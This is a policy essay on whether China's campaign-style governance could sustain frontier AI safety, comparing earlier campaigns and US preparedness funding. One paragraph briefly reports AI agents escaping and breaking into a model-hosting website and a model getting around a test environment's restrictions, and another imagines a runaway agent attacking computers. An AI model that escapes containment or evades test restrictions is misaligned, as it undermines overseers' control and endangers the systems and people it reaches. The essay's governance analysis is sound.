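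The same habit leaves a gap where a danger has not yet caused concern. In *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, Angela Zhang (2024) is more critical of the existing rules, arguing that they offer little protection and serve more to help the industry by giving it information and coordinating its efforts.

Graylin's account supports the third part of the forecast. His contacts close to the regulators said "safety" meant security and information control. He expects proposals about loss of control to make little progress, but thinks cooperation against criminals or terrorists who use AI for cyber, biological or chemical attacks is more promising. Coverage of frontier risk might therefore be uneven, with more testing for hacking ability than for deception.

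Graylin and Triolo attended the same conference but left with different impressions, perhaps because Graylin was describing laboratories and regulators while Triolo looked mostly at safety institutions. The latest national safety framework fits both accounts, since it treats loss of control as a serious risk but is voluntary. In guidelines issued in May 2026, the CAC and other agencies told developers of AI agents to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour. The guidelines list "operational loss of control" as a risk, so the subject is moving into more practical documents.

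A forecast of a mixture is hard to prove wrong because almost any outcome contains some lasting investment and some short campaigns. This one should count as wrong if, by the end of 2028, a Chinese agency routinely tests leading models for dangerous abilities before release and can legally block a release, which would favour lasting investment. It should also count as wrong if the CAC has by then let registration lapse between campaigns, since that would favour short campaigns.

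### How frontier AI compares with the earlier cases

Differences among the earlier campaigns help explain why some of their gains lasted. The ratings below are rough judgments based on those cases, and the last column applies the same criteria to frontier AI.

| | Poverty relief | Power-plant inspections | Disease control | Anti-corruption | Coal-mine safety | Frontier AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
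| Measurable results | Good | Very good | Mixed | Poor | Good | Poor |
| Cost of reversing compliance | Mixed | Low | Mixed | Low | High | Low |
| Permanent agency | Partial | Yes, but weak | Yes, but short of staff | Yes, and strong | Yes | No clear one |
| Leader's stake | Very high | Moderate | High in epidemics | Very high | Moderate | Rising |
| Conflict with growth | Low | High | Varies | Moderate | High, then lower | High |
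| Visible trigger | Weak | Smog | Outbreaks | Scandals | Explosions | Few so far |

**Results are easier to measure in some areas than in others.** Inspectors can check a roof, monitors record sulphur dioxide every hour, and mine operators cannot easily hide a large number of deaths. Health officials can count infections, but not the epidemics that good preparation prevented. The party's investigators count punishments because they cannot count undiscovered bribes. With frontier AI, regulators can count tests and safeguards, but they can learn very little about the risk from a year without a catastrophe.

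A campaign's gains should last longer if going back to the old behaviour is expensive. Reopening a closed mine costs money, but a plant can save money by switching off its scrubber. An official who has stopped taking bribes can start again at no expense. Poverty relief and disease control are mixed cases, because roads and drains remain but temporary jobs and vacant health posts can disappear. An AI company can skip its next safety test or remove a filter within days. It can also end months of restraint in a moment by publishing a model's weights, and that step is permanent because it can never take the weights back.

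**Permanent agency.** Anti-corruption has the strongest permanent agency, and coal has its own inspectors. City environmental bureaus are also permanent, but they have little power over companies that outrank them. The disease-control centres were understaffed. Poverty relief kept its teams and money within a broader rural policy. Several bodies work on frontier AI, but none has both the knowledge to test a leading model and clear power to stop it.

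Xi personally promised to end extreme poverty and has staked much of his authority on party discipline. Pollution and mine safety mattered to the leadership, but mostly as two problems among many. Epidemics get its full attention only while they last. Xi's statements on AI control are recent, and he has not yet set a target that would show whether he had failed.

**Conflict with growth.** Poverty relief brought money into poor counties, so local leaders had less reason to resist it. The clean-air and mine-safety campaigns reduced output, at least until better equipment and alternative jobs made compliance cheaper. The anti-corruption drive probably discouraged some investment by making officials cautious. Disease control costs little in years without a major outbreak, but zero-COVID closed whole cities. Frontier AI safety conflicts with growth when it delays a release or takes computing power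 from training, and developers told Graylin they found existing constraints burdensome. The conflict could ease if customers refused to buy AI agents they could not trust.

Smog, outbreaks, scandals and explosions gave earlier campaigns a trigger the public could see. Rural poverty was chronic, so the urgency came more from the party's 2020 deadline than from any visible event. The best-known AI incidents have mostly happened abroad or in tests. In July 2026, escaped OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. In August, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got around the restrictions of a British test environment. Neither incident caused a public disaster in China like those that have set off industrial crackdowns.

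No single factor separates the gains that lasted from those that faded. Power-plant inspections had the best measurements, but most of their effect disappeared because the inspectors left and cheating was easy. The leader was less personally involved in coal mine safety than in poverty relief, but mining still became safer because mine closures and machines were hard to undo and deaths could be counted. The anti-corruption drive had neither advantage, but it had a strong agency and Xi's backing.

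Frontier AI safety currently has neither combination. Of the six conditions, a permanent agency with legal power is probably the easiest for the government to create, since it wouldn't have to wait for a disaster or invent a perfect measurement. But five earlier cases are too few to show which condition matters most, and some of the conditions tend to occur together. For example, a leader who cares about a problem is more likely to create an agency for it.

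### What a campaign could and could not do

A campaign would be most useful in an emergency with a clear task and many people to coordinate. Suppose a widely used AI agent began breaking into other computers. The government could order cloud companies to stop running it, tell app stores to remove it and have every hospital and power company check its systems. Ordinary coordination between ministries could take weeks, and a single command structure could be considerably faster. Much of the work, such as repairing a security hole, would also need to be done only once.

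A rapid recall would work well for a model that runs only on its developer's servers, because the developer can switch it off. A recall of an open-weight model would be partial at best, because a campaign could remove copies from large Chinese platforms but not from private computers overseas.

Even a good emergency campaign needs preparation. Officials have to know which companies run the model, who has the power to stop it and which engineers can tell whether it has stopped. Foshan could respond quickly to chikungunya partly because it still had its chain of command from COVID-19. As far as public evidence shows, China has no such practised system for a runaway AI model. TC260's framework calls for one, including technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response.

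Emergency halts will also become more disruptive as the AI Plus programme puts AI agents into factories and public services. Officials who fear blame might switch off every AI system in a province, much as they closed factories that complied with the law before pollution inspections. A hospital or a power company might then lose software it relied on.

Campaigns are badly suited to evaluating new models because developers keep releasing them. SemiAnalysis counted 857 releases, an average of about 150 a year. At that rate, a three-month campaign would coincide with about 38 releases and miss the other 112 that year.

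A small permanent staff could do much better. If five specialists can complete an evaluation in two weeks, they can do about 25 a year. Six such teams, or 30 people, could cover all 150 releases, and fewer could cover the most capable ones. Real evaluations of dangerous abilities may take much longer, but even 300 people would be very few compared with the 3 million officials the poverty drive sent to villages, and the number of people is less of a constraint than skill, access and computing power.

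Several people told Graylin that American restrictions on advanced chips weaken safety, because companies short of computing power are more likely to cut corners on testing. The argument is plausible, but the companies have an obvious interest in making it, and they could use any extra chips to train bigger models. A rule reserving some computing time for safety tests would address this concern better than a company's promise.

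### A cycle found in democracies too

Attention to public problems also rises and falls in countries without campaigns. In 1972 the American economist Anthony Downs described an "issue-attention cycle" in US domestic politics. Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, list its five stages:

1. A problem exists, but the wider public pays little attention.
2. The public discovers it with alarm and expects a quick solution.
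3. People realize how much real progress would cost.
4. Interest gradually declines.
5. The problem enters a "post-problem" stage.

Downs, quoted by Cahn, called this last stage a "twilight realm" of lesser attention or "spasmodic recurrences of interest". The description would fit many Chinese campaigns, except that in China the leadership's attention usually matters more than the public's.

Peters and Hogwood tested the idea using 2,071 cases in which the US federal government created, replaced or abolished an organization between 1933 and 1982. Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade. In the areas they could compare, activity was on average 66 per cent higher after the peak than before it. The burst of attention had left behind agencies with staff, budgets and clients, so the government did not return to its earlier state. But the study counted organizational changes and did not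 measure whether an agency still had enough money or did its job well.

American spending on public health emergencies shows both sides of this. Before the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the anthrax letters that followed, state health departments typically received hundreds of thousands of dollars a year to prepare for bioterrorism. By 2007 they were getting tens of millions, according to Claims Journal's *D.C. Struggles to Ensure Public Spending is Helping U.S. Prepare for Bioterrorism* (2007). Much of the money came through grants from what is now called the Public Health Emergency Preparedness programme.

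| Fiscal year | Federal preparedness funding |
|---|---|
| 2002 | Nearly $1 billion |
| 2003 | $918 million or $970 million, depending on the source |
| 2009 | $689 million |
| 2023 | $735 million |

The 2002 figure comes from the *PHEP Timeline* of the CDC, the American disease-control agency. The higher 2003 figure and the 2009 figure come from DomPrep, a publication on emergency preparedness, which cites the CDC. The lower 2003 figure and the 2023 figure come from *Public Health Emergency Preparedness (PHEP) Cooperative Agreement* (2024) by TFAH, an advocacy group that wants the grants raised to $1 billion. Between 2003 and 2023, the grants fell by a fifth in cash terms and, by TFAH's calculation, by about half after inflation.

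Interest did return in short bursts. Congress provided $1.9 billion in extra money for outbreaks including pandemic flu in 2009, Ebola in 2014 and Zika in 2016, according to Healio's *Emergency preparedness improves in US following 9/11 terrorist attacks* (2017). Sharfstein and Lurie (2023) explain in *Public Health Emergency Preparedness After COVID‐19* that such surges had little lasting effect because the money was temporary and came with restrictions, so health departments could not easily use it to build a modern workforce or replace old computer systems. After the 2008 financial crisis, states and cities cut tens of thousands of public health jobs.

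In 2019 an international index still ranked the United States as the country best prepared for an epidemic. COVID-19 then killed more than a million Americans. Sharfstein and Lurie point out that long-term spending on vaccines and drugs did help produce COVID-19 vaccines very quickly. The research survived better than the local staff needed to test people, trace contacts and answer the public's questions.

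In 2007 the federal government could not show how its first $5 billion had made the country better prepared. GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2026), a report by the congressional watchdog, found that the health department still did not collect or analyse information on whether states had the recommended abilities. Without such evidence, a budget is harder to defend when nothing has gone wrong recently, and AI safety agencies would have the same difficulty.

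China's disease-control centres went through something similar after SARS, so neglect between emergencies is not distinctively Chinese. China's extreme methods are more distinctive. An American president cannot freeze every county leader in post until a target is met, and courts and elected state governments can resist orders to close whole industries. Decline in American institutions is also easier to see, because auditors and advocacy groups publish criticism of the government. The criticism did not restore the money, but it gave legislators a record of what had been lost. If a Chinese institute lost half its AI testers, outsiders might never find out.

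AI safety governance in the United States is not steady either. Its main testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, relies on voluntary agreements with companies and cannot block a release. According to the Asia Society's roadmap, the White House forced out the centre's new head in April 2026, four days after he or she started the job. In June officials reportedly told the centre to pause publication of its model evaluations.
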